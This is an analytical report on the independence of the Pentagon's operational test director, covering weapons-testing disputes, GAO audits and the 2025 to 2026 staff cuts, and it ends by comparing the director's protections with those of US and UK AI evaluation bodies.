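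### The P-8A: holding back a report to get a better test

The Navy's P-8A Poseidon aircraft hunts submarines and conducts surveillance at sea. The Navy first wanted to test it against engineering requirements, such as flying a given distance with a given load. The director rejected the plan because it covered neither of these main missions. The Navy's own operational testers agreed with the director, according to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, which draws on a briefing by the test office.

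The director then advised the Navy to consider postponing the test, because the aircraft had known hardware and software faults. The Navy went ahead and finished the test in 2013. About a month before the test began, the Navy had dropped the part on searching wide areas for submarines, having decided not to install an older search system when a better one was on the way.

The director reported that the P-8A was not effective for reconnaissance or for wide-area submarine search. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the Navy objected that the director was faulting the aircraft for lacking a capability the Navy had chosen to postpone. The director replied that the aircraft's concept of operations still included the full range of anti-submarine tasks. The Navy was entitled to wait for better equipment, but the members of Congress funding the aircraft needed to know that it could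 not yet search a wide area for submarines.

The search capability was due in a second version of the aircraft, and the Navy and the director could not agree on how to test it. The Navy offered highly structured trials in small areas. The director rejected these and announced that the report on the first version would not go out until the second had an approved test plan. The department needed that report before its full-rate decision, so the whole purchase now depended on the plan.

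The Navy conceded and budgeted more money for tests with more varied flights and sea conditions. The first version then went into full-rate production on schedule. The department had bought an aircraft that fell short in two important roles, which the law allows, and the director had secured a proper test of the next version. The statute does not mention this kind of trade, and a program office could fairly complain that the director was required to report on the aircraft and had used that duty to bargain.

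### Who pays for realism: the F-35, a destroyer and a carrier

In early 2012 the director warned that the department lacked the equipment to test the F-35 fighter against current threats. It needed better outdoor ranges, electronic warfare laboratories, and chambers that absorb electromagnetic waves. The F-35 program office agreed that the aircraft should face current threats but did not think it should pay for the improvements.

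The Office of the Secretary of Defense commissioned a study, which supported the director. In September 2012 the Secretary provided about $491 million from outside the F-35 program, partly to buy 22 emitters for the tests. This was a reasonable solution, since other weapons would use the equipment too. But program officials told GAO that they would start testing with whatever was available, to keep to the schedule.

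A dispute over a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer was harder to settle. The director wanted to fire antiship missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the destroyer's new radar and combat system. Safety rules prevent such close-range shots at a crewed ship. The Navy preferred to combine limited firings near a crewed ship with land-based tests, simulation and an existing test ship with a different combat system.

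Using the unmanned ship would add an estimated $320 million to $470 million, though the test office thought the Navy might recover about $230 million by later moving the equipment to a destroyer. The director disapproved the master plans for both the radar and the combat system. As of June 2015, the Deputy Secretary of Defense had not yet resolved the dispute.

The third dispute concerned the *Gerald R. Ford*, the first of a new class of aircraft carriers. In a shock trial, the Navy sets off an explosive charge underwater near a ship to see what breaks. In 2007 the Navy agreed with the director to hold the trial on the *Ford*. In 2011 it decided to wait for the second carrier, arguing that tests of individual components and lessons from other ships reduced the need. The director replied that earlier shock trials had shown component tests to be insufficient.

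Testing the *Ford* might have delayed its deployment by one to six months. Waiting for the next carrier would have delayed the trial by five to seven years, and by then faults would have been harder to correct across the class. In May 2015 the Navy offered to test the *Ford* after its first deployment, but the director wanted the trial before the crew entered a combat zone. The Navy held it in 2021. The test office then reported several "survivability improvement opportunities", according to the Stimson Center, but classified the details, so the public can't judge whether the findings justified the dispute.

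The test office told GAO that these three were the only disputes between 2010 and 2014 that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary had to settle. The director had no money to pay for a better test, so an expensive one needed a senior official willing to find the money or make the service find it.

### What 13 case studies show about the director's influence

Disputes are a poor guide to what the office did for the average weapon. In 1996 and 1997, GAO studied 13 systems in more detail. Its staff interviewed 12 of the test office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, and 27 of their counterparts in the services' test agencies. The auditors checked these accounts against test plans and reports where they could.

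| Effect of the director's oversight | Systems, out of 13 | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| More realistic tests | 9 | Ship crews, not specialists, operated the Tomahawk missile system |
| More tests | 8 | A missile-defense version of the Navy's Standard Missile got five flight tests, where the Navy had planned two safety flights |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | Air Force staff replaced the contractor in extracting data on a new AWACS radar |
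| Further tests after the initial one | 6 | The F-22's test plan had to cover two capabilities that would arrive later |
| A conclusion different from the service's | 5 | The director found Joint STARS unsuitable as tested |

The Javelin, an antitank missile that soldiers carry, is the clearest example. The Army had made more than 50 design changes to the missile since its first operational test in 1993. It thought technical tests of the changes were enough and did not plan another operational test until more than a year after full-rate production began. The director insisted on one before the decision to start full-rate production. In that test, soldiers carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, and some missiles failed to leave the launch tube. The cause was a badly designed restraining pin and wiring harness, which the Army redesigned before soldiers had to rely on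 the missile in combat.

Extra testing sometimes helped a program's case. The director made the Army compare its new Longbow Apache helicopter directly with the older Apache. In the tests, the new model scored 300 instances of lethality and never hit friendly forces, while the older one scored 75 and hit friendly forces 34 times. Without that comparison, the Army could not have made so strong a case for buying the Longbow.

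The V-22 takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The director's main concern about it at the time was that downwash from its rotors could endanger people and equipment beneath a hovering aircraft. Partly because of this concern, the program moved its downwash tests up from 1999 to 1997.

But GAO had included only systems that the test office and the services' lead test agencies identified as affected by the director, so it could describe how the director exercised influence but not how often. It had no similar weapons tested without a director to compare, and it could not measure how much program offices improved their plans because they expected the director to object. It also did not try to determine whether the extra tests were worth their cost.

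The interviews are better evidence that independence itself made a difference. The services' testers often complained that the director wanted too many tests, but they were nearly unanimous in supporting an independent office. Their complaints make that support more credible. They said they could more easily defend unpopular findings when the director separately backed them. They also told GAO that the services cooperated mainly because the director had to approve their plans. Without that power, an independent director might have produced good reports that program offices could ignore until it was too late to change the test.

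### Why programs ran late

Program offices have long blamed testers for delays. In 2011 the director reviewed the causes of delays, while the department's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, had a separate team look into the acquisition community's complaints. Both studies concluded that testing does not cause major delays or impose undue costs, and the two officials then signed a joint memorandum.

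The director's staff reviewed 67 major programs that had long delays or had exceeded the legal limits on cost growth. They sorted the causes into five categories: manufacturing and development, funding or scheduling, poor performance in developmental testing, poor performance in operational testing, and difficulties in conducting a test. Some programs had more than one cause, and the staff counted 158 in total.

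Of the 67 programs, 56 had performed badly in at least one kind of test. DOT&E counted 47 with problems in developmental testing and 35 with problems in operational testing. Only eight had trouble conducting a test, for example because a range was unavailable or instruments failed. Just one program, an Army battlefield communications system, was late solely because of a test. It had to wait a year because the unit due to test it had gone overseas.

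The F-35 program illustrates the director's point. DOT&E attributed its 2010 restructuring to late delivery of test aircraft, unrealistic assumptions about the pace of test flights, too few contractor staff and inadequate software laboratories.

Testing was also cheap compared with the weapons. In 78 programs, operational testing added an average of 0.65 percent to the cost of acquisition, or $65 million for a $10 billion program, and only seven programs spent more than 1.5 percent. However, a program pays most of this during the year or two of tests near the end of development, when it has little money left, so it can still be a large expense for the program manager that year.

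DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* repeated the exercise with 115 programs that were at least six months late. Of these, 87 had performance problems that emerged in testing, and 26 had trouble conducting a test, though each of those 26 also had another cause of delay. The office also used a statistical regression to estimate how each cause affected the length of the delay. Manufacturing and software problems had the clearest effect, with a p-value of 0.001. (A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association.) The p-value for trouble conducting a test was above 0.30, so the data gave no good reason to think that it made delays longer. The director argued that fixing the faults, "not the testing", causes delays.

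This is a good answer to the claim that tests themselves make programs late, but it doesn't address the whole complaint. The 2011 study measured delay against the latest published schedule, so if the director had demanded an extra six-month test early enough for the program to include it in that schedule, the test would not count as a delay. Neither study listed time spent arguing over a test plan as a separate cause. Both covered only troubled programs, so they could not compare testing in late programs with testing in on-time ones. A p-value above 0.30 is also weak evidence that a cause has no effect, especially when it applied to only 26 programs.

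The director also had an interest in the result. Carter was in charge of the officials who were complaining, so his agreement is stronger evidence than the percentages. But the studies provide little evidence about the value of independence, because many of the faults appeared in developmental testing, which the director did not control, and a tester employed by the program might have found some of the others. An independent director is more useful when people must decide whether to test for a fault and whether to tell Congress about it.

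### Forty-two disputes in 454 programs

In 2014 Congress ordered GAO to find out how often the director and the programs clashed. The director had overseen 454 programs in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and service officials identified 42 of them, about 9 percent, as having had significant disputes with the director. Over the same years the test office approved 245 master plans and 375 operational test plans. It disapproved 14 documents, one of which was an old version that a program had sent in by mistake.

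GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes, including those over the P-8A, the F-35, the destroyer and the carrier. It found that the director had valid concerns in all ten. Most of the disputes had ended, or seemed likely to end, in the director's favor. Seven had limited effects on cost and schedule.

One such dispute concerned the Army's Joint Assault Bridge, which an armored vehicle lays across a gap. The Army proposed to lay and recover the bridge 36 times in the operational test, but the director's statisticians calculated that the test needed at least 65 repetitions. The director and the Army's own test command also thought the proposed site, Aberdeen Proving Ground, was not realistic enough. The Army agreed to 66 repetitions at Fort Hood.

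In another case, the Air Force wanted a new long-range radar to run for an average of 720 hours between critical failures. The director doubted that anyone could justify, achieve or test that figure. Air Force officials resented the objection, which came shortly before a major review, but it led the Air Force to lower the requirement to 495 hours. Both sides later expected the radar to benefit.

The Marine Corps' Enhanced Combat Helmet program reported about 12 months of delay and $2 million in extra costs, which it blamed partly on a new testing standard from the director. The director blamed most of the delay on the manufacturer's problems and on additional tests that the program had chosen to run. The director also reported that the helmet's shell bent inward far enough to create a serious risk of injury or death. The Marine Corps considered the medical effects unknown and bought the helmet,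 preferring it to the existing one.

The count of 42 is unlikely to greatly understate the disputes that service officials remembered, since they had no obvious reason to hide their complaints. But the count may be low because program offices that expected to lose gave way before a dispute started, or because the director demanded little. GAO's early criticism of the office illustrates that few disputes can mean weak oversight. GAO's finding that the director was right on the substance is more informative than the low count, although GAO chose the ten cases by judgment and did not claim that they represented all 454 programs.

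### The case against the office

The complaints of delay are better founded for paperwork than for field tests. Service officials told GAO in 2015 that final approval of a test plan could take too long. Sometimes program staff agreed on a plan with one of the test office's action officers, and a senior official there then rejected it. Staff who have spent months negotiating and have a major review coming up have good reason to be annoyed, even if the final plan is better.

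The office also oversaw the operational testing of hundreds of programs. Their number rose from 279 to 348 between 2005 and 2010, then fell to about 315 a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief and Air Force Secretary, said the office was valuable but burdensome and that there might be some sense in reducing its scope.

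Some of this growth was the office's own choice. As early as 1996, one in eight programs on its list was there at the director's discretion. Between 1990 and 1997, the number of programs whose operational testing the office oversaw rose from 186 to 219, while its authorized positions for that work fell from 48 to 41. GAO urged the director to set priorities so that major weapons received enough attention.

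Critics also complained of duplicated oversight, since each service already had an operational test agency. DOT&E reported that operational tests still exposed serious problems that developmental testing had missed or could not have found, along with known problems that nobody had fixed. This supports operational testing, but the services could do it without a director above them. The five cases in which the director and a service drew different conclusions from a test are a better reply to the critics. William LaPlante, another former acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force's test center might lack the influence to get a fault corrected.

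The most serious disagreement was over what a test should measure. Program offices sign contracts to meet written requirements and dislike a tester who judges the weapon by something else. In two of the disputes GAO reviewed in 2015, program officials thought the director's reports obscured that their systems had met their requirements. The director answered that the reports stated this clearly but also had to describe the weapons' limitations.

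A 2011 test of the Virginia-class submarine supports the director. The Navy required the submarine's combat system to calculate a target's position, course and speed to a certain accuracy, because it assumed that an accurate calculation would lead to a torpedo hit. DOT&E found little relationship between accuracy and hits, so testing only the requirement would have misled the Navy.

The Army's Paladin howitzer is a harder case, because the director went some way beyond testing and into deciding what the Army should build. In 2011 the director pointed out that the howitzer's specifications would not protect the crew against the threats it was likely to meet. The Army changed the requirement so that the howitzer would travel only on cleared roads. The director, citing recent combat experience, thought this inadequate and recommended armor for the underside. The acquisition chief ordered the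 Army to develop and test an armor kit, a cheap precaution at an estimated $1.6 million. An office with that much influence needs someone above it who can refuse its recommendations, as the acquisition chief could have done here.

### Attempts to restrain the director

In 1994, the year before the attempt to repeal the office's statute, the department proposed legislation to reduce the director's scope and authority. A Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law had concluded in 1993 that the director required too much detail in reports, restricted the services' freedom in testing and kept contractors out of tests where the services wanted them. GAO opposed the department's proposal because it dealt with "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did not adopt it.

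In 2014 the House of Representatives passed a defense bill requiring the director to consider whether testing would raise a program's cost or delay it, and to ensure that testing did not "unnecessarily impede" schedules. POGO feared that acquisition officials would use the clause to press for smaller tests. The Senate committee wanted GAO to look for tests that exceeded what was needed to show that a program met its requirements. The Navy's first plan for the P-8A could have been acceptable under that standard.

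GAO's 2015 review came out of this effort, and its findings went against the office's critics. According to Inside Defense's *New GAO report refutes notion DOD weapons testers impede acquisition programs*, the review appeared just after Congress had again taken up legislation to remove obstacles blamed on the test office. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* attributed much of the legislation's wording to industry. POGO campaigns for strong testing, so its claim about who wrote the clauses warrants some caution. Asking a tester to consider cost is fair in any case, as long as the program office does not decide how much testing is adequate.

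Proposals to involve testers earlier threatened their independence more subtly. In 1995 the Secretary of Defense put the test office's staff on working teams with the program offices so that they could settle problems sooner. One of the test staff told GAO of being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people who were trying to reach agreement. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the director be a nonvoting member of the teams. Even without a vote, it can be hard to write an unfavorable report on a group's work after spending years in the group.

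By 2024 the test office itself wanted closer cooperation. Its draft rules would have placed testers in program offices and had them assess components during development. That August the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, proposed putting developmental and operational testing under a single official. In one version, both would have reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, much like the arrangement Congress ended in 1983.

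The Stimson Center essay objected that testers who help develop a weapon acquire a stake in its success. Supporters of earlier testing had good reasons too. In 1996 the inspector general had found that 4 of 15 systems entered operational testing before they were ready, often to keep to the schedule. Testers can give early warnings without joining the program office, as long as someone independent still decides whether the final test is adequate and writes the report on it.

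Officials have also limited what the public could read. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director's annual reports disappeared from the office's website. The office later reversed the decision and posted the reports for fiscal years 1999 to 2009, according to POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010*. Taking down whole reports hid ordinary faults along with the details of weapons' weaknesses that do need to stay secret in wartime. It required no change in the law and had no consequences for the officials responsible.

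### Testing computer networks already in use

By 2010 the test office's cybersecurity work extended beyond new weapons, and it was overseeing and funding assessments of systems and networks that the armed forces already used. The office reported that testers carried these out during major exercises of the services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. They assessed how well data and networks were protected, known as information assurance, and whether systems could work together. The director published the trends in the annual report. In 2014 the director issued guidance on testing whether weapons could withstand cyberattacks.

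Exercises are a good setting for a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, because ordinary staff are running the network and carrying out a mission during the attack. The team can find problems that a laboratory test of a password system might not reveal, such as a password that a tired officer has written on a note beside the screen. But commanders hold exercises to train their forces, and an attack that shuts down the network may ruin the training. Even commanders who want to know how secure the network is therefore have a reason to limit the red team.

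The director also has less power over a network in daily use than over a new aircraft, because the network has no full-rate production decision ahead of it. Its owners can keep using it while they dispute the findings. The services objected to follow-on tests of Joint STARS and the C-17 because the director's position is similarly weak after a purchase. The office also relied on analysts from federally funded research centers for its cyber assessments, which left it vulnerable when Hegseth ended its contractor support in 2025.

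## 2025 and 2026: how the test office was cut

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He ordered the test office to stop all work the law did not require. It was to do its remaining work with 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. The other civilians would get layoff notices within seven days and go on leave. The senior executives who ran the office went on leave immediately.

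Hegseth also ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to end the contracts that supplied the office with staff, again within seven days. The Under Secretary is one of the officials from whom the director is independent by law. After 60 days, the office could request contractors if it decided it needed them, and the Deputy Secretary would review the request.

The office had no Senate-confirmed director at the time. Raymond O'Toole had been acting director since January, his third time in the role, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth replaced him with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. The law requires a President to tell Congress the reasons for removing a confirmed director, but not for replacing an acting one.

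### The case for the cut

Hegseth cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work in the office. In a video reported on by DefenseScoop, he said he wanted troops to get what they needed faster. The Pentagon said the change would also return the office to its statutory purpose and show more trust in the services. The department was also trying to cut its workforce by 5 to 8 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon’s weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*.

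The office did some work that no statute mentions. Greg Zacharias, its chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, opposed the cut but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office had many unstated functions. One was to spread new testing technology, which the services lacked the people to do themselves. This extra work gave Hegseth some grounds for trimming the office, but it was not clear that anyone would take over what the office dropped.

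He made a broader argument in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). In other words, the department would accept more bad purchases so that troops would not have to fight without new weapons. That trade can make sense in a war, but the department discovers much of the operational risk through operational testing, such as when a missile fails to leave its launch tube. Less testing may therefore increase both kinds of risk.

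The claimed saving of more than $300 million a year is hard to check. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the office's fiscal 2025 budget at about $388.8 million, so Hegseth proposed to save more than three-quarters of it. Cutting about 100 civilian posts would save only about $25 million, even at a generous $250,000 each. Most of the saving had to come from contracts, probably including spending beyond the pay of the 100 to 200 contractor staff.

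In June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked to see the review behind the memo. She and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, later complained that the department had refused to give Congress any analysis of the cuts or the savings. Quade acknowledged in August that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review.

### The objections

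Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton crew could not oversee critical programs. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in *Warren to Hegseth* (2025) that the cut could break the law by leaving the office unable to carry out its legal duties. The most prominent objectors in Congress were Democrats, but they quoted a former Trump official who doubted that so few people could do everything the law required.

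The critics overstated some of their evidence. Warren and Norcross said the office's tests led to improvements in mine-resistant vehicles that saved more than 2,000 service members' lives. The tests may well have helped, but that figure seems to include every life the vehicles saved, not only those saved by the improvements.

Critics also suspected that Hegseth wanted to protect Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. Zacharias summed up the suspicion as "No testers, no failures." Warren and Norcross were concerned by press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome. Hegseth's memo did not mention the system, and the two members cited no evidence of retaliation beyond those reports.

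### August 2025: nearly 100 programs leave the oversight list

On 5 August 2025 the department told Senator Warren that the test office's list of programs it oversees had 251 entries. Two days later the office posted a new list, dated 31 July, with nearly 100 fewer. Warren and Norcross wrote in a letter that they suspected the department had deliberately given Congress the old number (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). But an office in the middle of layoffs might have sent it by mistake.

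The letter gives the number of programs removed as 94 in one place and 99 in another. POGO counted 152 programs left, which is consistent with 99 removals.

The office stopped overseeing the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which will augment or replace some Black Hawk helicopters. The Army was trying to speed up that program before testing was complete. The office also stopped overseeing several satellite and radar programs that could provide warning and tracking for Golden Dome. Warren and Norcross estimated that taxpayers were investing at least $74.5 billion in the programs removed from oversight.

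A program that meets the statutory definition of a major program should still be subject to the law after it is removed from the list, so the service would still need the director to approve its test plan. But the director can choose whether to oversee many other programs, and the office can stop overseeing those without asking Congress.

### December 2025: Congress changes the law but does not reverse the cut

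Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The House passed the final text by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Those votes were on the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of how members viewed the office. But Republicans chaired both armed services committees, so the office's supporters were not all Democrats.

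The act amended the director's statute. Section 904 required the Secretary to request enough money for the office and to fund its research-center contracts, which addressed the two things Hegseth had cut. By contrast, Section 1801 added a duty to align testing with the acquisition system's objectives.

Congress did not set a minimum number of staff, restore the lost posts or require the director to oversee any program that had left the list. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reported that the administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. A Secretary could defend that request by arguing that a smaller office needs less money.

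In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not submitted the report by May 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had also asked GAO to investigate.

### What GAO found in June 2026

GAO published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on 30 June, after an audit begun in January. GAO staff compared the test office's posts and structure before and after the memo. They interviewed officials from the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research center that supports the test office. GAO judged the staffing data reliable enough to describe the changes.

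| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table's starting figure of 89 is lower than the one in most accounts of the audit. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, so the table leaves out 37 posts. Some or all of these may have been in the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganization eliminated and which has no row in the table.

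Just after the memo, a defense official gave a third figure of 94 people, made up of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The official did not count vacant posts, but that does not explain the gap between 82 civilians and GAO's figure of 106 filled posts. The official may have left out people who were already leaving, or the civilians whom Hegseth sent back to the services that employed them.

The size of the cut depends on the measure. Authorized civilian posts fell by 76 percent, from 126 to 30. The cut was 52 percent when measured from the official's count of 94 people to the new ceiling of 45 civilian and military staff. None of these figures includes contractors.

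The limit of 15 military staff was higher than the 12 already in the office, so their share of the staff could rise from about an eighth to a third. These officers have recent experience using weapons, but they depend on their own service for their next job and promotion.

The office regained 15 civilian posts after June 2025, all in the warfare areas and the cyber program. The cyber program came close to its old size, but the land warfare staff got back only one of the 15 posts it had lost. Military Times dated the recovery to September 2025. If that is right, the December law did not cause it. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. A temporary funding law paused layoffs across the government in November.

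By GAO's count, the oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the four years before the cut. POGO's count was lower, at 152, perhaps because the public list left out classified programs. Some programs came off the list because they had finished testing, merged with other programs or ended. The office dropped others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

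Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programs for each authorized civilian post, compared with 2.1 before. The action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar and resisting jamming. A tester without that background may not notice that the simulated enemy in a test is too weak.

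Ending the contracts did further harm. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the department's raw test data, and when work on its contract stopped, the action officers lost access to that data for about two months. The director had a legal right to the data throughout. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information.

The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, and had provided continuity when administrations changed. The office gave their duties to lower-grade action officers, who kept their existing work as well. A junior deputy will find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is too easy. The current director told GAO that he or she was trying to make the deputy jobs full supervisory posts, though still below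 the old rank.

GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets the services skip many of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110. Without an earlier count, it is unclear how much of this gap the cuts caused. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests, since the law does not expressly require the director to oversee fast-track programs.

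GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, though it gave no examples in its summary. It made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether to require oversight of fast-track and classified programs, whether the director had enough authority over staffing, and whether the department needed its own store of test data.

The audit's firmest findings are its counts of posts and programs. For the effects on testing, GAO relied heavily on the action officers, who know the work best but have an interest in getting their colleagues back. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so because of the cuts. The lack of an identified case after one year is not very reassuring, because a fault that testers miss may stay hidden until troops use the weapon in combat.

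### July 2026: the annual reports leave the public website

On 30 July 2026, Amy Henninger, by then the director, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), readers would need a Common Access Card, an identity card the department issues only after an FBI background check. Using the Internet Archive, POGO found that on 14 May the office's website still listed every report since 2000.

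The department argued that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. The worry is reasonable, because one report might mention a radar's blind spot while another names the ships that carry the radar, and AI makes it easy to search thousands of pages for such connections.

But foreign intelligence services had already had years to download the old reports. The argument is stronger for future reports, though the director can put sensitive details in a classified version. The department also carried out the withdrawal poorly. On 17 August, POGO found that the department had removed the links but left many of the files on the public site, where anyone with the right address could open them. POGO then posted its own collection.

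The public lost easy access to a main source on weapons such as the F-35 fighter. Earlier in 2026, defense officials had also blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 by marking it "controlled unclassified". Officials took the test reports off the website after the September 2001 attacks too, but reporters and the public could still get printed copies then, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

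At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger promised Warren that the office's reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". Warren later accused her of a "dangerous reversal". On 12 August 2026, Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth, asking him to reverse the staff cuts and restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked 26 questions, including whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop from the oversight list, and requested answers by 26 August.

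Their legal argument about the reports was incomplete because it relied on section 139 of the U.S. Code, which entitles Congress to an unrestricted version but does not require anyone to post it online. POGO pointed to a separate law that requires the Pentagon to post on a public website any report it must by law submit to Congress. If that law applies here without an exception, the department broke it by requiring an access card to read the reports.

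### The 2027 defense bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 15 June, two weeks before GAO published its audit. Field (2026) noted in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version had provisions to enhance testing. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central repository of test facilities and allow regional test hubs. These measures might relieve shortages of ranges and equipment, but they would not give the director more staff.

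The House and Senate still had to agree on a final bill, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that this work was under way. Until they agree, the December 2025 changes remain Congress's main legislative response to the cut.

### Which protections held

Hegseth did not need to change the law to do any of this. The protections that held best require a specific person to take a specific action at a set time. The director must still sign the test plan, the full-rate decision must still wait for the director's report, and Congress must still receive the same report as the Secretary. If an official ignored one of these rules, others could point to the missing signature or report.

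In practice, the director nevertheless had less control over whether tests were adequate. The director can lawfully approve a plan that nobody in the office had the time or expertise to examine properly. A small staff also creates a backlog, and program offices will blame the director for the delay. The quickest way to clear the backlog is to ask fewer questions about each plan.

The protection of staff and money failed first, because the law required "sufficient" staff but set no number and gave nobody outside the department the power to enforce it. The rules on impartial contractors also did little to help, because they kept the director from using advisers with a conflict of interest but, before December 2025, did not guarantee the director any advisers. Access to data suffered next, since the office's legal right to the data was of little use while it could not reach the system that held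 it.

The rules on appointment and removal did not protect an acting director. Having a permanent director did not keep the annual reports public either. Henninger restricted them herself, and a director who is independent of the program offices can still agree with the Secretary about secrecy.

The seven protections also do not cover the choice of what to test. Congress defined which programs count as major and left many others to the director's discretion. Earlier directors used that discretion to add programs the law did not require them to oversee, but in 2025 the office, with far fewer staff, used it to drop programs from oversight.

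## 2023 to 2026: on whom evaluators of AI cyber capability depend

The main American and British evaluators of AI cyber capability have none of the test director's legal powers over data, test plans and reports. Developers supply their models by agreement and can stop. The government evaluators also rely on their governments for money and leaders, and private evaluators often need the developer's permission to publish.

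The table sets out their position in late 2026 against the seven protections.

| Protection | US center | UK AISI | Third-party evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | White House removed one director after four days; no permanent head in November 2026 | Government chooses the head | Evaluator chooses its own head, but the developer chooses the evaluator and sometimes approves its staff |
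| Reporting and publication | Administration halted assessment reports in June 2026 | Publishes some results itself; developers summarize others | Developer often reviews the text and can ask for redactions |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Developers' consent | Contract or invitation |
| Control of test adequacy | Designs its tests but cannot demand time or a particular version of a model | Same as the US center | Developer often sets the scope or has to agree to it |
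| Impartial contractors | General government rules on conflicts of interest | General government rules on conflicts of interest | Evaluators' own policies and the terms of each contract |
| Staff and money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Grants, donations or developers' fees |
| Effect on the decision | Nobody has to wait for its findings | Nobody has to wait for its findings | Nobody has to wait for their findings |

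### The US center, from its founding to the vacancy

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's testing guidelines, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the President's preferred term for AI.

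Neither new name came with a statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from summer 2026, lists the center's duties as managing the voluntary agreements, testing American and foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. Congress had not written any of these duties into law, though some members had drafted bills to do so. The administration could therefore drop any of them without Congress's approval.

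In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. The White House removed him four days into the job, which Transformer linked partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. A tester's ties to a company whose models the center will test are a legitimate concern, which a conflict-of-interest rule could have settled before the government hired him, while applying equally to people from other developers. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still running the center as acting director, so its leader was as easy to replace as the Pentagon's acting test director had been in 2025.

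In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began to ask why in August. The center continued to test, so officials may still have seen the results, but outsiders could no longer judge the tests or check whether anyone acted on the results. Congress has a statutory right to the test director's reports but not to the center's.

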